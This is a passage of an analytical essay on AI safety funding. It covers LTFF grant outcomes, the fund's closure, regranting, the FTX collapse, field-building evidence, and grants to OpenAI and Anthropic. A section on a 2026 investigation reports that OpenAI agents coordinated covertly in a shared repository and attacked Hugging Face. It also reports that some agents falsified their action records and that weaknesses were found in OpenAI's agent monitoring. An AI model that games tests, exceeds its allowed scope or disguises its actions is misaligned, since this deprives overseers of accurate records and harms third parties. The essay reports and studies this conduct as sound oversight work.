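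That reply justifies consulting a conflicted manager, but it is less convincing as a reason to let them vote, since they can explain a project and answer questions without helping to decide. The author compromised by seeking more outside references and still counting the manager's vote. References take little effort to get, so this was a reasonable rule for a $20,000 grant. But somebody else should have decided on a $150,000 grant to an organisation that employed the manager, even if only technically.

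### Sempere's review of the grantees

Nuño Sempere later checked how the grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds had turned out. He searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee and judged whether the project had done as well as expected. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because he thought others might see a conflict of interest.

| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of money |
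|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40%. The upper figure matches the share of the money that went to grants that met or exceeded expectations. By number, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did so, and the figure would be 74% if all six projects with unknown outcomes succeeded. Those six may well have achieved something, because when Sempere followed up on some obscure grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

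Evaluating even a well-documented grant like Miles's requires a lot of judgment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated a cost of about 7 cents a view and rated the grant more successful than expected. But Miles was also earning about $12,000 a year from supporters, so he might have made some of the videos without the grant. Sempere also could not tell whether the viewers became researchers or donors, which would matter far more than how many people watched.

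He also rated a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow as having met expectations, relying largely on its organiser's account. The centre had survived and moved its events online. The rating does not measure whether the grant reduced any risk from AI, since a project with modest aims can meet expectations without doing much good.

The number of successes is not very informative for a funder that relies on a few very successful grants. Suppose a fund makes 23 grants of equal size, of which 22 are worth what they cost and one is worth 50 times as much. That one grant produces 69% of the value. If it is among the six that Sempere could not assess, he has missed most of what the fund achieved. His categories also don't distinguish projects that did nothing from projects that did harm.

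Sempere found the result a little disappointing but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. That is possible, but careless grantmaking would also produce many failures. His more useful finding is that people who had already done similar work did noticeably better. A funder can check an applicant's past work quickly, but if it funds only people with such experience, it will miss newcomers who can't afford to work unpaid first.

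Sempere published only two of his individual assessments, because a mistaken verdict could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. He was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done a similar review.

Two years later, an outside evaluation, Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), gave the LTFF a top rating, partly for the quality of its applicants, and assigned it half the budget of a new fund for catastrophic risks. Both decisions were about where donors should give next, so they do not answer Sempere's question about what the earlier grants had achieved.

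### The closure in 2026

EA Funds, the part of CEA that ran the LTFF, closed it on August 11, 2026, and launched the Transformative AI Fund in its place. Since 2017, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each. Its managers had decided to leave together. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that a new team should not inherit the name because the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people.

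Parikh said he left partly because other funders now make many small grants and the managers have other work they consider more valuable, including Habryka's Lightcone Commons. He was also tired of the legal complications. The grants he liked best were often to individuals or companies, or for work close to politics, and these took up a disproportionate amount of CEA's time and exposed it to the most risk. He found himself changing which grants he would consider to suit CEA as his host.

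He divided the remaining money in two. About $2.8 million goes to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and the old managers make the final decisions. About $0.9 million goes to the new fund. Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One commenter welcomed this but said the fees were a smaller problem than the fact that many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

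The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who plans to hire a full-time grantmaker and publish reports every quarter. Its typical grants are $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. It still accepts applications from anyone at any time.

Parikh and Bergal drew different lessons from running the LTFF. Bergal saw its reliance on part-timers as a weakness and listed a full-time chair among several possible remedies. Parikh doubts that full-time grantmakers can develop the deep understanding that comes from doing research or building organisations, which is why the fund relied on people who did that work and made grants part-time. The evidence is better for Bergal's view, because the fund's slow replies are documented, while nobody has shown that part-timers choose better projects. The new fund can also consult working researchers on the few applications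 that need them.

Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* supports the new fund but does not apply the 2023 verdict to it, since its managers and remit have changed. That caution seems right for a fund with no track record yet.

### Budgets for regrantors

A regrantor with a budget can fund a project without persuading a committee. One enthusiast is also enough to get a project funded in the S-process, but a regrantor can act at any time and doesn't have to attend meetings where colleagues might raise objections. Bergal mentioned turning the LTFF into a group of independent regrantors as one way to relieve its bottleneck.

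The FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried financed from his cryptocurrency businesses, tried regranting on the largest scale. It launched in February 2022 and gave more than 100 people budgets for making grants, typically from $250,000 to a few million dollars. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million in grants and investments, including about $31 million through regrantors. The LTFF, which also had rolling applications, gave away $9.1 million in a full year.

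Manifund began a much smaller programme in 2023. Its regrantors publish their grants and their reasons, and applicants can receive money within days. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 22 regrantors and 331 grants, worth $5.1 million in all. The average is about $15,000 per grant and $25,000 per project, since some of the 201 projects received more than one grant. In the cycle that began in spring 2025, the regrantors used $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget. One regrantor gave $200,000 to Forethought, a research group, and $60,000 to a blogging fellowship.

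Budgets of this size limit how much a bad regrantor can waste, and the donor can decline to renew them. Publishing the grants also lets others see who funded what. Regranting is less helpful to applicants unknown to all 22 regrantors, because regrantors save time mainly by relying on existing contacts.

Two other small funders prioritize speed. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023 to fill urgent gaps with money from several donors. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, began making rapid grants to individuals and new projects in 2026. It started with about $400,000 and plans to increase that tenfold.

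### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

In November 2022 FTX's customers tried to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange could not pay them. Billions of dollars of their money had gone to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The fund had committed about $160 million by September, but it is unclear how much of that remained unpaid. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

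Groups that had already received their money also risked having to return it. American bankruptcy law allows the administrators of a failed company to reclaim certain payments from the two years before it filed, including those it made while insolvent without getting fair value in return. Because a donor doesn't get fair value in return for a grant, a charity could face a claim even if it had acted in good faith and spent the money.

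The Alignment Research Center, a technical safety group, decided to return its $1.25 million from FTX. FTX's administrators sought records from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, about $6.5 million it had received in 2022. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA and the LTFF, reached the largest settlement in the movement. It agreed to pay about $26.8 million, all the money it had received from FTX in 2022.

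FTX's collapse also hurt groups that had never taken its money. Open Philanthropy paused most new catastrophic-risk commitments while it reconsidered its bar for funding. Bergal wrote that the LTFF received more applications, that each decision was harder because there was less money elsewhere, and that the aftermath overwhelmed at least one manager. She thought the fund had been significantly less reliable in the eight months since the collapse. A former manager who had left because of work on the aftermath became sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision, and did not return.

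The collapse is weak evidence about regranting, because regrantors chose recipients but had no control over where the money came from. The grants that the Future Fund's own staff chose were just as exposed to non-payment and recovery claims, and they accounted for more of the money. Judging the regrantors would require a review like Sempere's of what their grantees achieved and whether another funder would have paid. The fund lasted only nine months, so most projects had too little time to produce results before their money was in doubt.

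Speed did make the donor's failure more harmful. Because the fund promised so much so quickly, many groups hired staff or turned down other work while relying on a single new donor. A funder can reduce this risk by holding the money before it promises a grant, whether a committee or a regrantor chooses the grant. That would have prevented unpaid grants, but not protected grantees from having to return money the donor had obtained by fraud.

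## Paying for research and for new researchers

Coefficient Giving spends almost as much on bringing people into AI safety as on technical research. Its technical research grants came to $157 million in 2025. Its capacity-building team, which does what other funders call field-building, gave away more than $150 million, according to Asya Bergal in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Bergal, the former chair of the LTFF, used to split her time between research grants and capacity-building, but moved to capacity-building full-time because she thought it did several times as much good, perhaps ten times. She thinks there is much better research to fund now than in 2021, but still thinks too few people work on recruiting and training.

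### From a grant to a lower risk

A research grant pays for researchers and computing power. The researchers find a way to make AI systems safer, or a way to measure how dangerous they are. AI companies or governments adopt the method or act on the measurement, and the risk of a catastrophe falls. A field-building grant pays for an earlier step, such as a course, a fellowship or a student group. Some participants take useful jobs that they would not otherwise have taken, and produce research. Companies or governments must then use that research for it to reduce the risk.

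| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Grants pay for researchers and computing power | observed |
| Researchers produce methods and measurements | observed, though their value is disputed |
| Companies or governments use the results | observed in some cases |
| The risk of catastrophe falls as a result | assumed |
| Programmes bring people into the field | observed |
| Those people would otherwise have done something less useful | mostly their own opinion |
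| They go on to produce useful research | observed for some of them |

Companies have used some of the measurements. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do, designed a prototype policy under which a developer adds safeguards as tests show its models becoming more capable. METR says many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) also describes a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and a risk assessment of an OpenAI model before its release. But a company can write a policy around safeguards it already planned, and it can release a model regardless of the assessment's results.

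Some people in the field doubt that the benefit comes through research. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one reader argued that most of it comes from helping people understand the stakes and from building tools for coordination between companies or countries. If that is right, counting papers is a poor way to judge either kind of grant. In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy similarly said that its early commitment to AI safety had contributed to greater awareness of the risks, but it described its role in that year's developments as "sometimes modest".

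### What drew people into the field

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people what had led them into work on the long-term future, including AI safety. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, mostly invited people whom staff or their advisers knew and expected to have especially valuable careers. The survey asked about 34 organisations, writings and groups. Respondents gave organisations 60–70% of the credit, writings 20–30%, and groups and discussion sites 10–20%. Conversations with particular people got about 30% on another measure that included them.

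Before the survey, Rose thought it plausible that a few efforts would be over 100 times as influential as the rest. The differences turned out to be much smaller. This counts slightly against hits-based giving, which relies on a few enormous successes. It doesn't refute the theory, because people tend to divide credit fairly evenly among several influences, and one recruit may later achieve far more than another.

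A second survey, in 2023, asked its 329 respondents to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and 12% one of the movement's conferences. Some of the other influences cost funders very little. Respondents mentioned the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Will MacAskill, Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Scott Alexander 101 times in total, compared with 82 times for university groups.

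The 60% figure is good evidence that these programmes reach people who end up in the field, but much weaker evidence that the programmes caused them to enter it. Suppose 1,000 students join university groups and 50 later work on AI safety, 45 of whom would have done so anyway. All 50 could honestly name their group as a major influence, although the groups added only five people. To estimate how many people the groups added, Open Philanthropy would have needed to know what happened to similar students who had no group to join.

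Both surveys also left out most of the people whom the programmes put off. Rose described the 2020 results as "primarily data about success stories". Even so, respondents were more likely to report bad experiences with organisations and writings linked to the rationalist community around the website LessWrong. Bergal accepts that field-building can do harm by misrepresenting ideas, alienating possible allies or empowering the wrong people, and gives Sam Bankman-Fried as an example of such harm. She thinks the benefits have been substantially larger, but calls this a personal best guess.

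### What became of the trainees

MATS, a 12-week programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, has the most impressive record. It trained more than 450 people in its first three and a half years. MATS says that 80% of those who finished before 2025 now work on AI safety or security, and that 10% co-founded a still-active organisation or company in the field. But MATS chose able people who already wanted to work on AI safety, so many of them would probably have done so without it.

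BlueDot asked its former students whether they would be working on AI safety without its course. Of the 342 people in its 2022 cohort, 123 later worked full-time on AI safety, but only 20 of them would not have been doing so without the course, according to EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*. Crediting the course with all 123 would overstate its effect about sixfold. Even the 20 is uncertain, since people are not very good at judging what they would have done otherwise. MATS may make more difference to each person because it is longer and more intensive, or less because its applicants are already more committed.

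Surveys of MATS alumni cannot settle this. The late 2025 survey had 123 respondents. MATS warns that participation was voluntary, that successful alumni were more likely to respond, and that respondents' opinions of the program's effect are not a controlled estimate.

For its summer 2026 cohort of about 120, MATS reviewed all applications centrally for the first time. If the reviewers ranked applicants on a common scale, MATS could run a better test by comparing the careers of those who just got in with those who just missed. The two groups would be about equally able, so a difference between them would mostly be due to the programme. With 30 people from one cohort in each group, a gap between 80% and 60% working in AI safety could easily be chance, so MATS would have to combine several cohorts. It would also have to keep track of people it had turned down.

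Apollo Research is an example of how much a single MATS graduate can achieve. Marius Hobbhahn was a doctoral student in machine learning when the LTFF gave him a grant in 2022. He went through MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo, which studies whether AI systems scheme, or secretly pursue goals of their own. Manifund's regrantors gave it $335,000 later that year, and *Regranting in 2026* credits it with the first empirical tests for scheming. Hobbhahn says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", and MATS uses the quote in its recruiting.

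He is in a better position than anyone to know. But the LTFF and Manifund can make a similar claim about their own grants. If Apollo needed all three funders, each can truthfully claim all of Apollo as its counterfactual impact, and adding up their claims would count Apollo three times.

Newcomers may also find it harder to get useful jobs than before. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that employers were hiring so selectively that promising candidates could not get in, and that automation was raising the standard further. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that about half the people who start in the next year will never become as good at research as AI systems. Bergal's defenders reply that the field also needs policy staff, managers and communicators, and that some university students do useful work within a year.

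### What a recruit costs

The usual argument for field-building is that a researcher who persuades an equally talented friend to join the field nearly doubles their own lifetime impact. *Now what?* objects that if everyone did this, nobody would do the research. Bergal's post provides some evidence for this concern. It profiles nine people whose work she considers valuable, and five of them went on to jobs in grantmaking, training, events or outreach.

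Salaries are a bigger problem for the argument. Suppose BlueDot's course had cost $1 million (an invented figure). Each of the 20 extra people would have cost $50,000 to recruit. If each works for five years at a cost of $150,000 a year, the total is $800,000 per person, or $160,000 per year of work. Hiring someone already in the field costs $150,000 a year, so recruiting is not a cheap way to get research if AI safety donors also pay the recruits' salaries.

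Training new researchers can still be a good investment if there is nobody suitable left to hire, or if governments, universities or companies pay the salaries. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, which suggests the first condition holds. The MATS interviews are less encouraging, because they suggest that employers already turn away promising beginners. Training more beginners won't quickly relieve a shortage of experienced researchers.

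The Center for AI Safety commissioned a more formal comparison in 2023. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers a fellowship, an online course, a university group and research stipends for undergraduates. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers a prize, a workshop and a social event at a machine learning conference. Both papers estimate how many "quality-adjusted research years" each programme produces, meaning years of research weighted by quality and relevance. In the tentative results, the professional programmes compared favourably with paying for research directly.

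These results depend heavily on how much better than average a programme's recruits are assumed to be. Assuming that they are ten times as productive makes the programme look ten times as good. One reader who ran the code for the student models could not find where a tenfold difference came from, because the average ability he printed out was one. The Center deserves credit for publishing code that he could run, but it also had an interest in the answer, since field-building is part of its own work. According to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023), it had received $4.0 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation that April. The Center's results are also in weighted research years, which do not measure how much the research reduces risk.

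Buck Shlegeris leads Redwood Research, which hired people to do research. MATS trained people to do it elsewhere, and Shlegeris told Bergal that it was very unclear which of the two had produced more. He thought MATS was at least competitive, and that anyone who had advised against working on it in the early days had been badly wrong.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In August 2026 METR and Redwood published a joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on how OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in July and had accidentally given many of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found that they could leave each other messages in a shared software repository. They sent more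 than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Two of the investigators worked for METR, including Ajeya Cotra, who had written Open Philanthropy's forecast of transformative AI. The other investigator was Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, whom METR had hired as a contractor. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them, but gave them about $400,000 of free access to its models for the analysis.

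Philanthropy therefore helped mainly by keeping people available outside the AI companies to do this work at short notice. *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* explains that METR has to compete with those companies for staff, and that fundraising limits how many people it can hire. Its first large grant, which METR announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED. METR also thanks Longview's pooled funds, the SFF, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute. It does not name Coefficient Giving, although its list ends with "many others". Before METR became independent, it was part of the Alignment Research Center, which apparently received about $1.5 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2022.

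Redwood depended more on Coefficient Giving. Stan says a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving paid for the investigation. If that grant is part of the money Coefficient Giving has recommended for Redwood's next two years, it pays mostly for later work, and Redwood's earlier grants better explain why Greenblatt was available. Without effective altruist money, METR might still have found other donors and sent its own staff, but Redwood would probably not have existed in anything like its present form.

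The investigators concluded in their report that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. They also found that in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record by disguising one command as another. This matters because companies rely on such records to find out what their agents have done. The findings are preliminary, since three people could not read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable".

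The investigation's effects are harder to determine. OpenAI drew partly on the investigation for its own report, published the same day. It also gave the investigators better data after they pointed out gaps. In October, METR's *Updates* announced that a METR employee and a Redwood employee had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had discovered new vulnerabilities. Finding them is useful if OpenAI fixes them. But OpenAI might have allowed these tests without the August report, and the investigators had not examined its plans for preventing another attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

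One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A public explanation of the attack could influence governments and other companies as well as OpenAI. Nobody knows yet whether it has lowered the risk of a catastrophe.

Even with donors' money, the investigators depended on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the arrangement, and it limited the number of direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say they disclosed anything important that it removed. They also admit that they were wary of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about the text. A reader of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) raised the same problem, noting that companies could withdraw from that assessment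 without anyone knowing. More grants won't solve this, but a law giving investigators a right of access might.

### Graduates who join AI companies

Many trainees go to work for the companies whose products worry the funders. MATS lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among its alumni's employers. Some do safety research there, but others work on capabilities, which means making AI more powerful.

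One commenter on Bergal's post used invented numbers to argue that this might not matter much. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. A better ratio isn't enough on its own, because the extra capabilities researchers also leave less time for safety work. But if every researcher contributes equally, capabilities advance 5% faster and safety research 50% faster, so the field completes about 43% more safety work before AI reaches any given level. With these numbers, a programme does harm only if it produces more than ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher.

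A commenter speaking for the MATS programme said that its long-term career data show eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities, which is about 12 in capabilities for every 100 in safety. Another reader calculated from MATS's 2024 survey that there were only about 3 for every 100. The difference may be because alumni who work on capabilities were less likely to answer the survey.

Another commenter gave a more serious example, arguing that earlier efforts to spread concern about AI had helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that field-building had therefore probably done more harm than good. Habryka replied that anyone who counts harms that broadly must count benefits just as broadly, including the existence of a community that has thought about the problem for decades. Bergal thinks the world would have faced the same risks with less preparation without this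 movement. Neither view can be tested, since nobody knows when these companies or others like them would otherwise have appeared.

Bergal's argument is stronger for the present. AI companies now attract so much money and talent that a few hundred more recruits can hardly speed them up, even if earlier recruits did. Habryka still sees a big difference between programmes. He distrusts those that mostly send people to places where they will have incentives to build more powerful AI, and favours those that put people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. By that standard, a job at METR is a better result than a job at OpenAI, but MATS counts both in the same total.

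### Research that companies can use

A safety researcher can also make AI more powerful by accident. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The method began partly as safety research and later helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

By the commenter's numbers, eight alumni work in safety for each one in capabilities, so MATS does harm only if the average safety researcher also advances capabilities as much as about ten ordinary capabilities researchers. That seems very unlikely for the average researcher, but a single discovery could have an effect that large. Funders who expect most of the good to come from a few grants should expect the same of the harm.

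Another commenter on the post worried that methods for keeping current systems under control may encourage companies to release more capable ones, until they reach a system on which the methods fail. The commenter thought that much of the work at MATS was on such short-term control, though not necessarily by mistake. The best reply is that later researchers may need reliable systems to help them solve the harder problem. This assumes that companies won't release new systems faster than researchers can make them safe.

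Companies have their own reasons to make models follow instructions, so a grant for that purpose may pay for research that would have happened anyway. Similarly, if METR recruits someone who would otherwise have done safety research at Anthropic, the field gains only the difference in value between the two jobs. That difference could still be large, because a company has little reason to pay for research that might make it look bad. For example, OpenAI could not have done the Hugging Face investigation alone, because a report by its own staff would not have been independent. The case for a grant is weaker when a company would pay for the same experiment and use the result in its next product.

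### Whose agenda the field follows

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues have studied how people in AI safety came to agree on the field's problems. Their paper *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety drew several communities together, and describes four ways these ideas developed and spread: careers advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Open Philanthropy paid for examples of all four, including Cotra's forecast and the AI Worldviews Contest. The abstract of a talk by Ahmed, published by Princeton CITP, adds that members of this community now work throughout industry, universities and policy organisations, so their moral convictions influence wider debates.

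*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers the simple definition of AI safety as any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and argues that people in the field often talk as if it were something else. Under the simple definition, work on discrimination by today's algorithms would count as much as work on human extinction, but the funders described here pay for very little work on discrimination. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own institutions, but may have lost some of its strengths.

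The funders did not necessarily create the agenda. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about dangerous AI well before Open Philanthropy took it up, and the 2023 survey suggests that their writings still draw people into the field. Ahmed and her colleagues examine only one community in depth, so their study can't show what AI safety researchers would have worked on with different donors. Some people in the field also think most alignment research is useless, which would be surprising if funding produced agreement.

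People who disagree about methods can still share a view of which problem matters. A researcher who doubts that AI could cause extinction is less likely to apply to these programmes, to get in, or to find a job afterwards. Some participants go on to choose the grants. Max Nadeau taught at a training course run by Redwood, interned there, got to know Cotra and then took a job at Open Philanthropy, where he works on grants for technical AI safety. He may be very good at it, but the field's own institutions trained him, so his view of what counts as promising research is unlikely to be independent of theirs.

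## Grants to and investments in AI companies

A funder worried about AI companies can try to influence one from the inside. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. In 2021 Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had just founded. Critics say these decisions sped up development of the technology the donors feared and made them reluctant to oppose Anthropic.

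### Why a funder would want an early voice

An AI developer is easiest to influence while it is small, because its leaders are still deciding what to publish, how to test their systems and who can overrule them. Investors who want influence later must pay far more for it. Anthropic raised $124 million in the round that Moskovitz and Tallinn joined. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, a round in February 2026 valued the company at $380 billion. At that valuation, $124 million would buy about 0.03% of the company.

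Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) gives another reason. The staff thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing the risks. They also found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead. A close relationship with a leading developer would help them respond to many possible situations, whereas a particular line of research might turn out to be irrelevant.

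This reasoning assumes that the funder will still have its voice when the important decisions come, and that the developer will listen.

### The OpenAI grant of 2017

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a larger grant of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it chose. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, careful analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

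Open Philanthropy's staff thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but the case for the grant depended on the partnership with OpenAI, which at the time worked mostly on making AI more capable. The staff hoped that Karnofsky's involvement would lead to more safety research there, and that a leading developer's interest would make the subject more respectable elsewhere. They also expected to learn about the field and get to know its top researchers.

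Open Philanthropy had not always agreed with OpenAI. When OpenAI launched in 2015, it emphasised distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought keeping some breakthroughs secret might prove safer. By 2017, OpenAI had published statements closer to Open Philanthropy's view. The funder no longer knew of any clear disagreements, but would not have been surprised by new ones.

Open Philanthropy disclosed personal ties at the end of the grant page. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

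This was candid, but the ties mattered to the decision. The staff considered OpenAI and DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, the two best organisations to get involved with. They based this largely on the views of their technical advisers, at least two of whom worked for OpenAI. The staff also consulted other AI laboratories and safety groups, and OpenAI did become as important as they expected. Still, a funder considering an unusually large grant should not have relied on the recipient's employees to assess the recipient's importance.

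### What critics said at the time

In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Ben Hoffman argued that the grant was a mistake whether or not OpenAI's research was leading towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If it was, a second strong laboratory would pressure DeepMind to hurry, and both might neglect safety for fear of finishing second. OpenAI would also help new competitors by publishing its results. If the research was not leading towards superintelligence, which Hoffman thought more likely, the grant diverted money, talent and Karnofsky's time from groups that worked directly on alignment, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

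Some readers objected that DeepMind already had many rivals before OpenAI existed, including large research groups at Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu. Another reader thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, had done far more to start a race because it had embarrassed governments and scientists in Asia. These readers were right that Hoffman's account of a two-way race was too simple, but the presence of many competitors does not justify funding another. A better reply was that AI researchers would take safety work more seriously if it came from an organisation that also did excellent AI research.

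A second post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), argued that the seat's low price was a bad sign. OpenAI's backers had promised it about $1 billion, and Open Philanthropy had apparently got a board seat for 3% of that. Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it was getting something else, and the obvious candidate was the public support of a major AI safety funder. People who later wanted to work on safety, or donate to it, would take the grant as an endorsement.

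One reader doubted that OpenAI needed an endorsement, since it had famous founders and no trouble hiring. Another pointed out that a $1 billion pledge is not the same as $1 billion in cash, so $30 million might matter more than it seemed. Hoffman answered that, if so, Open Philanthropy would be helping to expand an organisation that made AI more dangerous.

OpenAI may also have just wanted Karnofsky's advice. Moskovitz later recalled that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, had invited them to join in without pressing them for money. He added that young companies normally give board seats to their major backers. His account makes the seat seem less like a purchase, but Open Philanthropy still endorsed OpenAI, whether or not OpenAI had asked it to.

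### What the board seat achieved

Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped found Anthropic in 2021. According to Moskovitz, Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz was not sure what more he could legally share, and said that a single director's influence is hard to establish anyway.

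In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. Outsiders can't answer that because they don't know which decisions Karnofsky argued for or what the other directors would have done without him.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment over four years. Some defenders of the grant have pointed to this promise, but Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier. If OpenAI's computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, as the computation used to train leading models had been growing, the promised amount would be less than 0.1% of the company's computing power in 2027. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for this work within a year of the promise.

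In November 2023 four of OpenAI's directors removed Altman as chief executive. One of them, Helen Toner, had formerly worked at Open Philanthropy and had joined the board in 2021. Almost all of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors lost their seats.

The $30 million grant in 2017 is only loosely connected to the attempt to remove Altman. Open Philanthropy held its own board seat for only a few years, and OpenAI might have appointed Toner without the grant. The directors complained about Altman's honesty with the board, not about a particular dangerous system. Nobody can say with confidence that the grant led to the attempt, so the attempt's failure is not good evidence that the grant failed.

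OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the dismissal last without the support of staff and investors, which suggests that a board seat brings limited power. A director who joins early may also leave too soon. Open Philanthropy had expected OpenAI to matter most if AI advanced quickly, but Karnofsky left the board the year before ChatGPT appeared. His influence may have outlasted his time on the board, for instance through people OpenAI hired or habits it formed, but no public evidence shows that it did.

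### The investments in Anthropic

Tallinn had invested early in DeepMind and sat on its board. When he heard that Dario Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company, he contacted Amodei at once, and he later led Anthropic's $124 million round. He said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". If a company is going to find investors anyway, he would rather they worry about the risks.

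He had doubts even then, because another strong laboratory could intensify the competition. He argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy and did not take one himself. Muehlhauser joined the board and left in 2024.

Tallinn has since defended his general policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent founders have no trouble raising money, so his refusal would not have stopped Anthropic. He also gives more as his wealth grows, and he thinks the world will need his donations most if AI advances quickly. Shares in an AI company therefore work as a kind of insurance. For example, a stake that would be worth $50 million if progress is slow and $1 billion if it is fast gives the donor the most to spend when safety work is most urgent.

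The insurance pays out only if the donor can sell the shares in time, which is difficult while the company is private. Tallinn admits that his policy does not work well if very little time is left.

An investment can also signal approval. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, declined to invest in Anthropic partly for this reason and partly because he feared that owning shares would bias him. Tallinn says the signal made him hesitate too, but it isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had refused to invest.

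He has criticised Anthropic despite owning shares in it. In 2023 he told Semafor that Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen, but that he was not sure it, or anyone, should be building such systems. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. He said his "Plan A" had failed, and he now wanted governments to limit the computing power that developers can use for training. By his own account, then, his investments had given him little influence over how fast the companies moved.

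Moskovitz's stake was worth an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025, according to Forbes India. He and Tuna had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle early that year. Tuna said they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. Neither they nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI.

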